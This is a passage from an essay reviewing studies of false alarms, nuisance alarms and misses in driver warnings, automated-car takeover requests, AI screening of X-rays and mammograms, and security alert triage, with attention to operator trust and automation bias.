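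Song and Wolfe (2026) point out in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* that the same warning can seem false or merely unnecessary, depending on whether the driver can think of a plausible reason for it. A driver who never notices the cyclist who set off the warning will take it for a false alarm.

### Two systems with the same error rate

Lees and Lee tested the difference with 64 drivers aged 20 to 35, who drove through a simulated town for about 27 minutes. Everyone encountered the same 17 events. Twelve were harmless, such as a car that edged into the driver's lane at a junction and stopped. Four began in the same ways but became dangerous, for example when the car at the junction pulled out. In the last event, a parked car suddenly entered the road.

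One group of 16 drivers had no warning system, and a second had an accurate one that sounded only for the five dangerous events. The other two groups had systems that sounded for those five events and gave 12 more alarms. The extra alarms coincided with the 12 harmless events in the nuisance group and came 100 metres before or after those events in the false-alarm group. Drivers in these two groups needed only five of the 17 alarms, a PPV of 0.29. Half of each of the four groups also searched for phrases on a touchscreen while driving.

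Drivers braked after 82% of the nuisance alarms but 35% of the false ones. This difference is weak evidence about compliance, because a car in the lane is a reason to brake with or without an alarm. The four events that became dangerous are a better test, since all three systems gave correct warnings of them. Drivers who had experienced nuisance alarms braked more often than any other group. Drivers who had experienced false alarms slowed down less than those with the accurate or the nuisance-prone system and swerved more often, much like drivers with no warnings. The groups did not differ measurably in the last, fastest event, and collisions were rare in every group.

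Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.8 with the system prone to nuisance alarms, 3.3 with the accurate system and 2.5 with the system prone to false alarms. Lees and Lee conclude that nuisance alarms increase trust and compliance, while false alarms reduce them. The two imperfect systems clearly differ, but the evidence that either differs from the accurate system is weaker. Lees and Lee describe trust in the nuisance-prone and accurate systems as similar. The reported p-value for the drop from 3.3 to 2.5 is 0.038, which seems to leave out the correction for multiple comparisons that the paper describes. The corrected value would be about 0.09.

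The higher compliance also has another possible explanation. Drivers with the nuisance-prone system often reacted to a dangerous event before the alarm sounded, so they were responding to the road rather than the alarm. The earlier alarms may have taught them which situations to watch, which would be a benefit of the alarms but not compliance with them.

The experiment is consistent with the idea that compliance depends on PPV if an alarm counts as correct whenever another vehicle was getting in the way. By that measure, the nuisance-prone system was right every time, and the other system was right only five times in 17. The experiment seems to contradict the idea if alarms count as correct only when the driver had to act, because both systems were then right five times in 17.

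Accurate warnings also had drawbacks. Among drivers who were not using the touchscreen, those with the accurate system took longer to release the accelerator than those with no system, perhaps because they were waiting for the alarm. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2002) likewise found in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems* that drivers recognised hazards later when an expected alarm did not come, and that excessive trust caused significant delays. In *Imperfect vehicle collision avoidance warning systems can aid distracted drivers*, a simulator study of 43 people, the more reliable warnings led drivers to follow the car in front more closely.

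### Whether later studies agree

*Cooperative warning systems* (Naujoks, Kiesel and Neukum, 2016), the closest later test, partly supports the distinction. In this simulator study, 80 drivers met 12 conflicts with road users hidden from view, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. A picture on the windscreen warned assisted drivers about two seconds before they would have to brake hard, and half of them also heard a tone. Some systems were always right, while others gave eight extra alarms, either for no visible reason or because of someone who might have entered the road but did not, which made their PPV 0.6.

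The table shows how much earlier drivers braked than those without warnings, and how often they came within one second of a collision.

| | Always right | With false alarms | With nuisance alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and tone: braked earlier by | 1.06 s | 0.93 s | 1.21 s |
| Picture and tone: near misses | 12% | 19% | 1% |
| Picture only: braked earlier by | 1.00 s | 0.93 s | 0.94 s |
| Picture only: near misses | 6% | 9% | 16% |

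With the tone, the results resemble those of Lees and Lee. Drivers braked 0.28 seconds later after experiencing false alarms than after nuisance alarms, a difference of about four metres at 50 km/h. Without the tone, the type of error made no significant difference, and drivers with nuisance alarms had the most near misses. Naujoks and colleagues suggest that people forgive a false alarm more easily when it is less urgent. They may be right, but each group had only ten drivers, and the evidence that the tone changed the effect of errors was borderline (p = 0.057).

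Both kinds of error mattered much less than having a warning at all. Without one, drivers had near misses in 78% of the conflicts, four times as many as with the worst of the six systems.

Drivers rated the reliability of the perfect system at 4.75 out of 5, the nuisance-prone one at 3.35 and the one prone to false alarms at 2.65, so the ratings do not suggest that nuisance alarms increase trust. Drivers noticed that nuisance alarms were errors but judged them less harshly than false alarms. Naujoks and colleagues also cite a contrary result from Cotté, Meyer and Coughlin (2001), who found that drivers complied less with simulated collision warnings after both kinds of alarm, even when an object beside the road could explain the alarm.

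The benefit of nuisance alarms may also fade. *Unnecessary Alarms in Driving* (Kaß, 2019) reports four simulator studies in which drivers responded moderately to nuisance alarms at first and less strongly after several. They liked these alarms less than useful ones, but did not think worse of the system as a whole. Kaß considers the overall effects fairly harmless.

Together, these studies give good reason to think that false alarms do more damage than nuisance alarms. Lees and Lee, and half of the later experiment, support the stronger claim that nuisance alarms make drivers respond better than an error-free system would. Neither study followed drivers for more than about an hour of driving.

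### When a warning adds nothing to the view

Song and Wolfe studied false alarms in two experiments with real dashcam footage. In the first, 46 drivers aged 18 to 25 watched clips of one to five seconds, each containing a hazard, and pressed a key to show whether it was on the left or the right. Three quick beeps sounded 0.5 seconds before the hazard began, 0.25 seconds before, as it began, or 0.1 seconds after. A fifth of the clips had no beeps.

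Warning beeps made people respond faster at every timing, even when the beeps came late. The earliest beeps shortened responses by about 0.4 seconds but lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. The warnings still helped when they missed one hazard in five.

The second experiment introduced false alarms. Half of the clips had no hazard, and 48 new participants first had to decide whether there was one. For one group, 80% of the beeps were correct, and for the other, 50%. All beeps for real hazards now came as the hazard began. The beeps made no measurable difference to how quickly or accurately either group detected hazards, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by about 12 to 1 for speed and 19 to 1 for accuracy.

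Ignoring the less reliable beeps was sensible, because half of all clips contained a hazard and a beep that was right half the time carried no information. Ignoring beeps that were right 80% of the time is more surprising. It may reflect a severe cry-wolf effect, but hazards had also become half as common since the first experiment, and the task had changed from saying where the hazard was to saying whether there was one. In the first experiment a hazard was always coming, so participants could safely treat a beep as a signal to respond immediately. Participants still heard the beeps, since they were quicker to report a safe clip as safe if it had contained a beep.

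Song and Wolfe suggest that people may tolerate only a limited number of false alarms in a session. Their participants experienced at least 20, compared with eight or fewer in several simulator studies where unreliable warnings still helped. But those studies differ in other ways, so any such limit is a guess.

A simpler explanation may be that the beeps gave people no information they could not see for themselves. The participants had no other task, were looking at the road and detected over 90% of the hazards anyway. Naujoks and colleagues tested warnings that were right only 60% of the time yet prevented most near misses, because they alerted drivers to people and vehicles hidden behind parked cars or oncoming traffic. In Lees and Lee's experiment, even the system prone to false alarms helped drivers react sooner if they were busy with the touchscreen. An unreliable warning may be useful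 mainly when the driver is looking elsewhere or can't see the hazard.

### Requests to take over from an automated car

Some cars can drive themselves in limited conditions but prompt the driver to take over in situations they can't handle. A false takeover request interrupts the driver, but if the system fails to issue a necessary one, the car keeps heading for an obstacle while the driver may be looking at a screen.

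*Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues, 2022) compared false alarms and misses in a desktop simulator. Students played Tetris while the car drove, and every 25 seconds they rated their trust in it from 0 to 10. Each student encountered eight takeover events over two drives. In one group all eight takeover requests were valid, in another four were false, and in a third the car missed four of the eight hazards. The analysis covered 59 students.

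| Takeover requests | Average trust |
|---|---|
| All valid | 7.97 |
| Four of eight false | 7.70 |
| Four of eight missed | 5.60 |

Misses lowered trust sharply, while false alarms had no significant effect. This contradicts the claim that false alarms do more harm, but it makes sense because a false request interrupts Tetris for a few seconds, whereas a miss could cause a crash. The students also knew in advance which errors to expect, which may have softened the effect of the false alarms.

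The result concerns trust in the car, not compliance with its requests. A driver can trust a car that issues too many takeover requests, and perhaps see it as cautious, but still take longer to respond to each one. Ayoub and colleagues do not compare how quickly the three groups took over, so the experiment does not show whether the false requests weakened the response to valid ones.

Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2019), in *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving*, found a similar pattern with 19 students, who each completed 16 three-minute drives with four hazards. Trust, on a five-point scale, averaged 3.51 when the car gave an alarm for every hazard and 3.18 when it gave none. When the car gave one false alarm in addition to four correct ones, trust averaged 3.29 or 3.44, depending on when the false alarm came, and neither average was significantly below 3.51. The comparison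 is uneven because it sets one false alarm against four misses. In the ten seconds after a false alarm, trust fell in 38 of 151 drives and rose in 28.

Differences between people explain some of this variation. Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2023), in *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, sorted 70 students from what appears to be the same Tetris experiment into 31 "believers", whose trust tended to grow, 23 "oscillators", whose trust followed recent events, and 16 "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low or fell. The type of error a student experienced was the best single predictor of their group, but it alone predicted the group correctly only 60% of the time. Adding measures of emotion, personality and prior trust raised this to about 90%, which overstates the model's accuracy because the researchers had used the same measures to form the groups.

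### Why earlier warnings seem less necessary

An early warning gives the driver more time, but it also sounds while the situation can still resolve itself. In *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, Jones (2007) describes this as a fundamental trade-off for collision warnings.

Suppose a driver travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) approaches a car that has stopped to turn. The driver needs one second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The driver's car travels 10 metres during the reaction time and another 8.3 metres during braking, so the warning has to come at least 18.3 metres before the stopped car.

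| Warning given | Distance left | Result if the car ahead stays put |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s before impact | 40 m | Stops with 21.7 m to spare |
| 2 s before impact | 20 m | Stops with 1.7 m to spare |
| 1.5 s before impact | 15 m | Hits it at about 23 km/h |

Suppose that in 95 of 100 such approaches, the car ahead completes its turn within two seconds. A system that warns four seconds before impact will sound 100 times, and 95 of those alarms will be unnecessary. A system that waits until two seconds before impact will sound only five times, each time with good reason, but it will leave a driver who is slow to react almost no time to respond. The detector is correct in both cases, because there was always a car in the way.

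Drivers can often tell which of the 100 cases they are in. According to Kaß, conventional systems predict a collision from physical measurements alone, while drivers also consider their own plans and what they think others intend. A driver who sees another car's indicator flashing expects that car to turn, and a driver about to change lanes knows that the gap ahead will not matter. The earlier the system has to predict, the more its accuracy suffers from not knowing these intentions.

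Delaying the warning does not remove the problem entirely, because a warning that comes after the driver has started braking is also unnecessary. Song and Wolfe cite a simulator study by Abe and Richardson (2006) in which warnings this late led to poor trust and compliance.

### Warnings on real roads

Alarms are much rarer on real roads than in simulators. Lees and Lee cite a field test by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with a collision warning system. The warning sounded about once every 100 miles, and there were 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles. At that rate, a driver would need to cover about 2,700 miles to get the 12 false alarms that Lees and Lee's own participants got in under half an hour. Drivers on real roads therefore have much more time to forget each false alarm, but fewer chances to learn what triggers the system.

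Kaß reports that about half of all forward-collision alarms in studies of everyday driving were nuisance alarms, meaning that the system followed its rules correctly but the driver responded little or not at all. This definition may overstate the share somewhat, since it also includes cases where a driver overlooked a useful warning and avoided a crash by luck.

Even so, the systems appear to prevent crashes. Song and Wolfe cite two analyses of crash data in which cars with forward-collision warnings crashed less often. They also cite an on-road study in which drivers with warnings reacted faster when they got too close to the car in front, but tended to follow it more closely.

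These benefits depend on drivers leaving the warnings on. In the simulator, errors did not significantly reduce drivers' willingness to use the system every day. Average willingness was 4.30 out of 5 with perfect warnings, 3.85 with false alarms and 3.90 with nuisance alarms. But drivers gave these ratings after a single drive of about 45 minutes. Naujoks and colleagues suspect that owners might switch a system off within the first few drives if it is prone to false alarms, but keep it on if it is prone to nuisance alarms. If so, simulator studies understate the harm from false alarms, because participants can't switch the system off.

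Needless activations are more serious with automatic emergency braking than with warnings alone. A driver can ignore an unnecessary beep, but a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Suppose an avoidable crash does 100 units of harm, a needless beep does 1 and needless hard braking does 20. By the rule for a rational operator, the beep is worthwhile when the chance of a crash is above about 1%, but braking is worthwhile only above about 17%. A car that uses the same threshold for both will warn too late or brake too often.

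## AI that screens images for human inspectors

Software that screens X-rays or camera images marks a place on the image, usually with a coloured frame, and the inspector then judges the same image. This makes an alarm easier to check than a collision warning, which gives the driver only a sound, because the evidence is already on the screen. The mark also draws the inspector's eyes to one part of the image. The AuntMinnie radiology news article *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at the areas it flagged and less at the rest of the breast.

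Marking a suspected target on the image helps if the mark is in the right place. If the image contains a target but the mark is somewhere else, the mark is called a miscue. It is a false alarm about the marked place, and it distracts the inspector from the real target. An alarm that gave no location would count as a hit in the same case, because the image contained a target.

### Miscues at an airport checkpoint

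Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested how much miscues affect professional screeners. They analysed results from 99 of the 112 airport security screeners they recruited, excluding seven who found unusually few targets and six who did not finish. Each screener had up to 15 seconds to judge each of 534 X-ray images of cabin bags. Of these bags, 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife.

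A simulated explosives detector put a red frame around anything that might be explosive. It marked 48 of the 64 bombs (a hit rate of 75%) and made 32 wrong marks on the 470 bags without a bomb (a false-alarm rate of 7%). The three groups of screeners differed only in where those 32 wrong marks appeared.

| Group | Wrong marks on harmless bags | Wrong marks on bags with a gun or knife | Marked bags containing a prohibited article | Bombs found | Trust (1 to 7) |
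|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 32 | 0 | 48 of 80 | 93% | 2.86 |
| Miscues | 0 | 32 | 80 of 80 | 92% | 3.02 |
| Both | 16 | 16 | 64 of 80 | 90% | 3.04 |

The share of knives that screeners found was about 8 percentage points lower in the two groups with miscues than in the group with only false alarms. The type of error had no significant effect on trust, response times or how many bombs screeners found. Screeners must have found at least about 10 of the 16 bombs that the detector missed, so they were not relying only on the red frames.

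A drop of eight percentage points means that screeners missed between two and three more of the 32 knives. In the miscue group, 16 of the knife bags had a misplaced mark, so if those marks caused the whole drop, each made a miss about 16 points more likely. In the mixed group, only eight knife bags had one, so the same drop would mean about 32 points for each. Huegli and colleagues suggest that the effects differed because screeners in the miscue group could learn that a mark on something harmless meant there was a prohibited article elsewhere in the bag. In the mixed group, a bag with a wrong mark might contain nothing prohibited. The mixed group also found fewer guns than the false-alarm group, although guns are easier to recognise than knives.

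Screeners complied with a mark by rejecting the bag and clicking on the marked area. They complied with correct marks far more often than with wrong ones, and they complied with wrong marks least often in the miscue group. Huegli and colleagues take this as a sign that screeners recognised many of the miscues. But a screener who spotted the gun would click on it instead of the marked area, which would lower compliance even if they had not thought about the mark.

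Every marked bag in the miscue group contained a prohibited item, so a screener who sent all of them for a search would have missed none of those items. Huegli and colleagues recommend that checkpoints search every marked bag, with screeners still inspecting every image for other threats. Current multi-view machines typically have false-alarm rates of 6% to 20%, which can slow a checkpoint, so some countries let screeners dismiss marks on the screen without a search. At a 7% rate, searching every marked bag would mean searching 70 of every 1,000 harmless bags.

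The experiment had no group without a detector, so it shows which errors were worse but not whether the detector helped.

### How people rate a detector's errors

Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, asked people to rate individual errors, whereas a trust questionnaire at the end of a session gives one score for the whole system. In three experiments, each with 33 new participants, people watched sequences of ten images taken from the front of a train. Müller had added red highlights by hand to show which people an AI had supposedly detected. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how well the AI had done its job.

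| Experiment | No errors | One type of error | Another type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0 | Missed someone hard to see: 66.2 | Missed someone in plain view: 53.9 |
| 2 | 95.1 | Missed someone hard to see: 65.3 | False alarm: 78.8 |
| 3 | 95.8 | Missed someone hard to see: 71.5 | The same miss plus a false alarm: 65.1 |

In the second experiment, a miss lowered the rating by about 30 points and a false alarm by about 16. (Müller's text reports 21.2 for the false alarm, but the drop calculated from the average ratings is 16.3.) A false alarm on top of a miss lowered the rating by only another 6.4 points, so people did not simply add up the errors. They saw the original image beside the highlighted one, which made both kinds of error easy to see. Under those conditions they judged misses more harshly than false alarms, whereas Dixon and colleagues measured performance and found that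 false alarms did more harm.

The position of the missed person mattered most. The table gives the ratings for people who were hard to see in the first experiment.

| Position of the missed person | Under 40 m away | 40–80 m | Over 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the train's path | 36.3 | 56.9 | 62.3 |
| Outside it | 68.6 | 76.5 | 81.9 |

Participants took danger into account when rating the AI, even though Müller had told them that its only task was to detect people and that it could not assess danger. This is an unfair way to judge the detector, but someone deciding whether the train is safe is right to care about danger. Danger also explains much of the difference in ratings between misses and false alarms, because almost no false alarms concerned objects on the track. Among errors outside the train's path, participants rated misses lower than false alarms only when the person was within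 40 metres.

Participants also gave lower ratings when the missed person was the only one in the scene and when the miss lasted more than two of the ten images. They rated whole sequences lower than the average rating of the individual images, so a few poorly rated images had a disproportionate effect on the overall rating.

These participants were laypeople judging recordings. False alarms did not stop a train or interrupt anyone's work, and nobody experienced hundreds of them. The ratings are good evidence of how someone might judge such a system in a safety audit, but little evidence of how a driver would treat its alarms after a month.

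### Early computer-aided mammography

This problem has been studied longest in radiology. Early computer-aided detection (CAD) put prompts on mammograms to help readers notice areas they might overlook. One widely studied system caught about 90% of cancers but placed an average of two prompts per case. In a British trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without it, and on average the prompts made no significant difference.

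Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, wanted to estimate how often readers make mistakes when the system misses a cancer, because the trial had included too few such cases. They chose 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the system had left unmarked or marked only in the wrong place. Twenty readers judged the cases with the system's prompts and recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for more tests. To find out whether the prompts or the difficulty of the cases was responsible, the researchers had 19 other readers judge the same cases without prompts. The table shows how often each group made the right recall decision.

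| Case | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, marked | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Readers did worst when the system gave a false all-clear. But the comparison probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the group with prompts also did worse on correctly marked cancers, by nine points, although that difference was not significant. If those nine points reflect a difference between the readers, subtracting them leaves about 16 of the 25 points for unmarked cancers and only four of the 13 for miscues. Readers with prompts also recalled fewer healthy women, so they may have been less willing to recall anyone.

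In a later analysis, *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) avoided this problem by comparing the same readers with and without prompts in the original trial. They examined what readers had marked on 45 cancers that at least one of them had failed to recall. A correct prompt made readers about 2 percentage points more likely to judge a cancerous area suspicious, while the lack of one made them about 4 points less likely to do so. A false prompt made them about 5 points more likely to judge a harmless area suspicious. The gains and losses on cancers roughly cancelled out, which explains the trial's null result. The prompts seemed to help the weaker readers and to harm the best ones on some moderately difficult cancers.

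In the analysis, about 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer were based on the wrong part of the image, so counting recalls alone would overstate how often readers had found the cancer. There were 196 such recalls with prompts and 196 without, so prompts did not make them more common.

### Following a wrong mark or a wrong all-clear

In a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026, ten readers judged 60 mammograms without AI and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The set included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that on the missed cancers, readers' median sensitivity (here, the share of cancers they recalled) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On the wrongly marked healthy cases, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to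 39%.

Surprisingly, readers were better at clearing healthy women when the AI placed false marks on the images. The cases were evidently difficult, since most readers had wrongly recalled these women when they saw no marks. The tool also showed a score with each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers. In one healthy case, three marks had scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, and the number of readers who wrongly marked something fell from six to two. As in the 2004 study, readers with the aid recalled fewer women both with and without cancer. Some of that change could come from seeing the cases a second time, because every reader worked without AI first.

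Eye tracking gives some evidence that readers searched less. On cancers that the AI missed, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Fixations also shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, but AuntMinnie links this drop to the missed cancers, while the researchers' abstract, *Automation bias in action* (2026), links it to the false marks. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers attribute the undetected cancers to reduced search effort. But a 6% drop in fixation rate seems small next to a 32-point drop in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it, an explanation that Alberdi and colleagues suggested in 2004.

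Other studies found that readers, especially inexperienced ones, did follow wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw a rating supposedly given by an AI before rating each mammogram themselves on a standard scale of suspicion. The first ten AI ratings were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak spots in brain arteries, with and without AI marks.

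| Readers | Correct mammogram ratings: right suggestion → wrong suggestion | Scans without an aneurysm rated unremarkable: no AI → false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

Experience protected readers against false marks on brain scans much better than against wrong ratings of mammograms. An expert can look closely at a marked artery and decide whether it has a bulge, but a suspicion rating is a matter of degree, so it is harder to be sure that the AI is wrong. The brain-scan percentages come from only 30 readings per group, so the exact figures are uncertain.

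Recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output may limit the harm from wrong AI feedback. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays on their own first and could revise their answers after seeing the AI's. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. These losses are much smaller than those in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, but the tasks also differed, so making a diagnosis first may not be the reason.

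### When nearly every mark is false

In most of these experiments, targets were far more common than they are in inspectors' real work. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a 2025 paper on the German programme, radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. At airports, targets appear in about 2% to 4% of images, and the rate is that high only because the authorities insert fake ones and run covert tests.

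The table shows what the detector in the airport experiment would do at different base rates, with its hit rate and false-alarm rate unchanged.

| Bags with a bomb | Marks that are correct | False marks per bomb marked | Unmarked bags per missed bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (the experiment) | 60% | 0.7 | 28 |
| 2% | 18% | 4.6 | 183 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 93 | 3,717 |

At the lowest base rate, the detector would make 93 false marks for each real bomb it found, and its value would depend mostly on how well screeners dismissed the false marks without also dismissing the bomb. Searching unmarked bags would also seem almost pointless, since only about one in 3,700 would contain a bomb.

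Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, explain how these two problems can reinforce each other. When a system marks almost anything suspicious, readers learn that an unmarked image is very probably normal. They also spend time examining the false marks, which leaves less for searching the rest. Readers can therefore miss more unmarked targets without being careless, and even if they distrust the marks. They may also set a higher threshold for recalling women, because a screening programme can follow up only a limited number. In the 2026 mammography study, readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none.

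The ScreenTrustCAD trial, which covered nearly 55,000 women, shows how radiologists responded to flags. Two radiologists and an AI examined each mammogram separately, and a panel of radiologists discussed any that at least one of the three had flagged. The first two columns come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and the last is calculated from those two.

| Flagged by | Women recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
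|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The panel dismissed more than 95% of the cases that only the AI had flagged, yet it found twice as many cancers per 1,000 of these cases as per 1,000 that only one radiologist had flagged. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* interprets the recall rates as a sign that radiologists trust people up to three times as much as AI. The panel may also have been good at picking out the few real cancers, since it was looking at the images. The recall rates cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody tested the women whose cases the panel dismissed. Cancers that appear in these women before their next screening would show how many cases it wrongly dismissed.

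People who are good at dismissing an AI's false alarms can still be less accurate overall if it raises too many. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers made the final decision after a first opinion from either an AI or a person. The odds that they would correct a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8%, compared with 85.0% with a human first reader) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

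### Detection and recall in breast-screening programmes

In large trials, AI appears to improve screening, although the laboratory results might suggest it would do the opposite. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the first randomised trial of AI in a screening programme, the software sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the high-risk cases and one read the rest, whereas in the comparison group two radiologists read every case. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the comparison group. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, with no significant rise in false positives.

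Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more does not prove that readers missed fewer. The number of interval cancers, those that women discover between screenings, is a better test. It was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper also cites two non-randomised studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%.

These results are compatible with the large losses in the reader studies. If an AI missed 10% of cancers and readers became 32 percentage points less likely to find those, the drop seen in the 2026 experiment, overall sensitivity would fall by 3.2 points. Readers would only have to become about 3.6 points better at finding the other 90% to make up for it. In the experiment, the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers, so the same drop had a much larger effect on overall sensitivity.

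The effect on recall is less consistent. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 meta-analysis, compares recall rates with and without AI as a ratio. A ratio below 1 means that fewer women had to return for tests when AI was used.

| Programme | Recall with AI relative to recall without | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI (Sweden) | 1.08 | 0.99–1.17 |
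| German programme | 0.97 | 0.94–1.02 |
| Danish programme | 0.80 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Spanish programme | 1.13 | 1.02–1.26 |
| US practice using 3D mammography | 0.79 | 0.70–0.89 |

The meta-analysis attributes these differences to where each programme set its threshold and how it resolved disagreements, not to the algorithms. The ScreenTrustCAD figures fit this explanation, since the panel's decisions determined how many of the AI's flags became recalls.

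In programmes such as MASAI, a low score also changes the procedure, because only one radiologist then reads the case. If that radiologist searches less carefully, there is no second reader to catch what they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study from 2026, gives an idea of which cancers an AI may score too low. The newer version of the AI gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers. The older version's figure for interval cancers was similar, at 45.0%. Some interval cancers were probably not yet visible on the screening image, so a more careful reader could have found only some of those that the AI scored lower.

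## AI that monitors systems and flags content

In breast screening, a radiologist still reads the images that the AI scores as low-risk. Software that monitors computer networks, social media or school cameras handles far more cases than people could review, so nobody looks at most of what it lets through. For example, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Facebook and Instagram users produced hundreds of billions of posts and other items in three months, and the company removed less than 1% of them.

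False flags also harm people who don't operate the system. A false collision warning annoys the driver who hears it, but a false flag on a post or a camera image can lead to a penalty or a police search for someone who never chose to use the system. Errors can therefore reduce trust among the people being monitored as well as among operators.

| | After a false flag | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
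| Operator | Wastes time, and may respond less to later flags | Often never finds out |
| Person flagged | May lose a post, an account or a sense of safety, and may avoid the place or service | – |
| Person the system should protect | Loses protection if operators stop responding | Suffers the harm, and may stop trusting whoever promised protection |

To discover errors, operators often depend on appeals from people the system flagged and reports from people it failed to protect. If either group gives up on the system, operators learn less about how well it works.

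### Security alerts

Many organisations have a security operations centre, where analysts watch for attacks on the organisation's computers. Detection software sends them alerts, and they triage each one, either escalating it for investigation or closing it. The software often adds a confidence score, such as 0.8, to estimate how likely the activity is to be malicious.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) argues that these scores can mislead analysts because they don't reflect how much worse a missed attack is than a needless investigation. If a missed attack is ten times worse, the same ratio as in the earlier collision example, the threshold for investigating should be only about 9%, so an analyst who waits for a high score will close many alerts that are real attacks.

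The paper applies three rules to the scores from two standard detectors on a public dataset of network traffic. Each missed attack adds 10 to the loss, and each false alarm adds 1.

| Detector | Escalate if the score is at least | Missed attacks | False alarms | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
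| Logistic regression | 0.09, after calibration | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | 0.09, after calibration | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

(Calibration adjusts the scores so that about 80% of the alerts with a score of 0.8 are real attacks.)

Each "analyst" was one of these fixed rules, not a person, and the paper leaves an experiment with 40 students and practitioners to future work. The 0.7 rule represents an analyst who sees uncalibrated scores and escalates too rarely, but the paper assumes this behaviour without testing it. The results therefore show the effect of moving a threshold, not how a confidence display affects trust.

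The low threshold cut the loss to about a sixth of what the 0.5 rule produced with one detector, and to about a fifteenth with the other. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the paper used the same ten-to-one ratio to choose the threshold and to score the results. The proposed system also escalates any alert scoring close to 0.5 as a precaution, but this has no effect because those alerts are already far above the 0.09 threshold.

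With logistic regression, the low threshold caught 21,407 more attacks than the 0.5 threshold and raised 7,437 more false alarms. Attacks are usually much rarer on a real network. If they were 1,000 times rarer and the detector and threshold stayed the same, each extra attack caught would bring about 350 extra false alarms, which is far too many if a miss is treated as ten times as bad as a false alarm. The scores would need recalibrating for the new base rate. The calculation also holds only if an analyst would examine the last of those alerts as carefully as the first.

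Interviews and surveys can show what analysts find difficult, but not how many true alerts they close. Chowdhury and Tanvir cite a 2022 study of analysts' views by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, with "99% false positives" in its title, and other research that links poor alerts and heavy volumes to harder decisions. In hospitals, staff surveys suggested a bigger problem than direct observation did, so analysts may also overstate how much they ignore. They could equally understate it, because a true alert they close by mistake looks like any other closed alert until the attack does visible damage.

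### Meta's attempt to reduce wrongful removals

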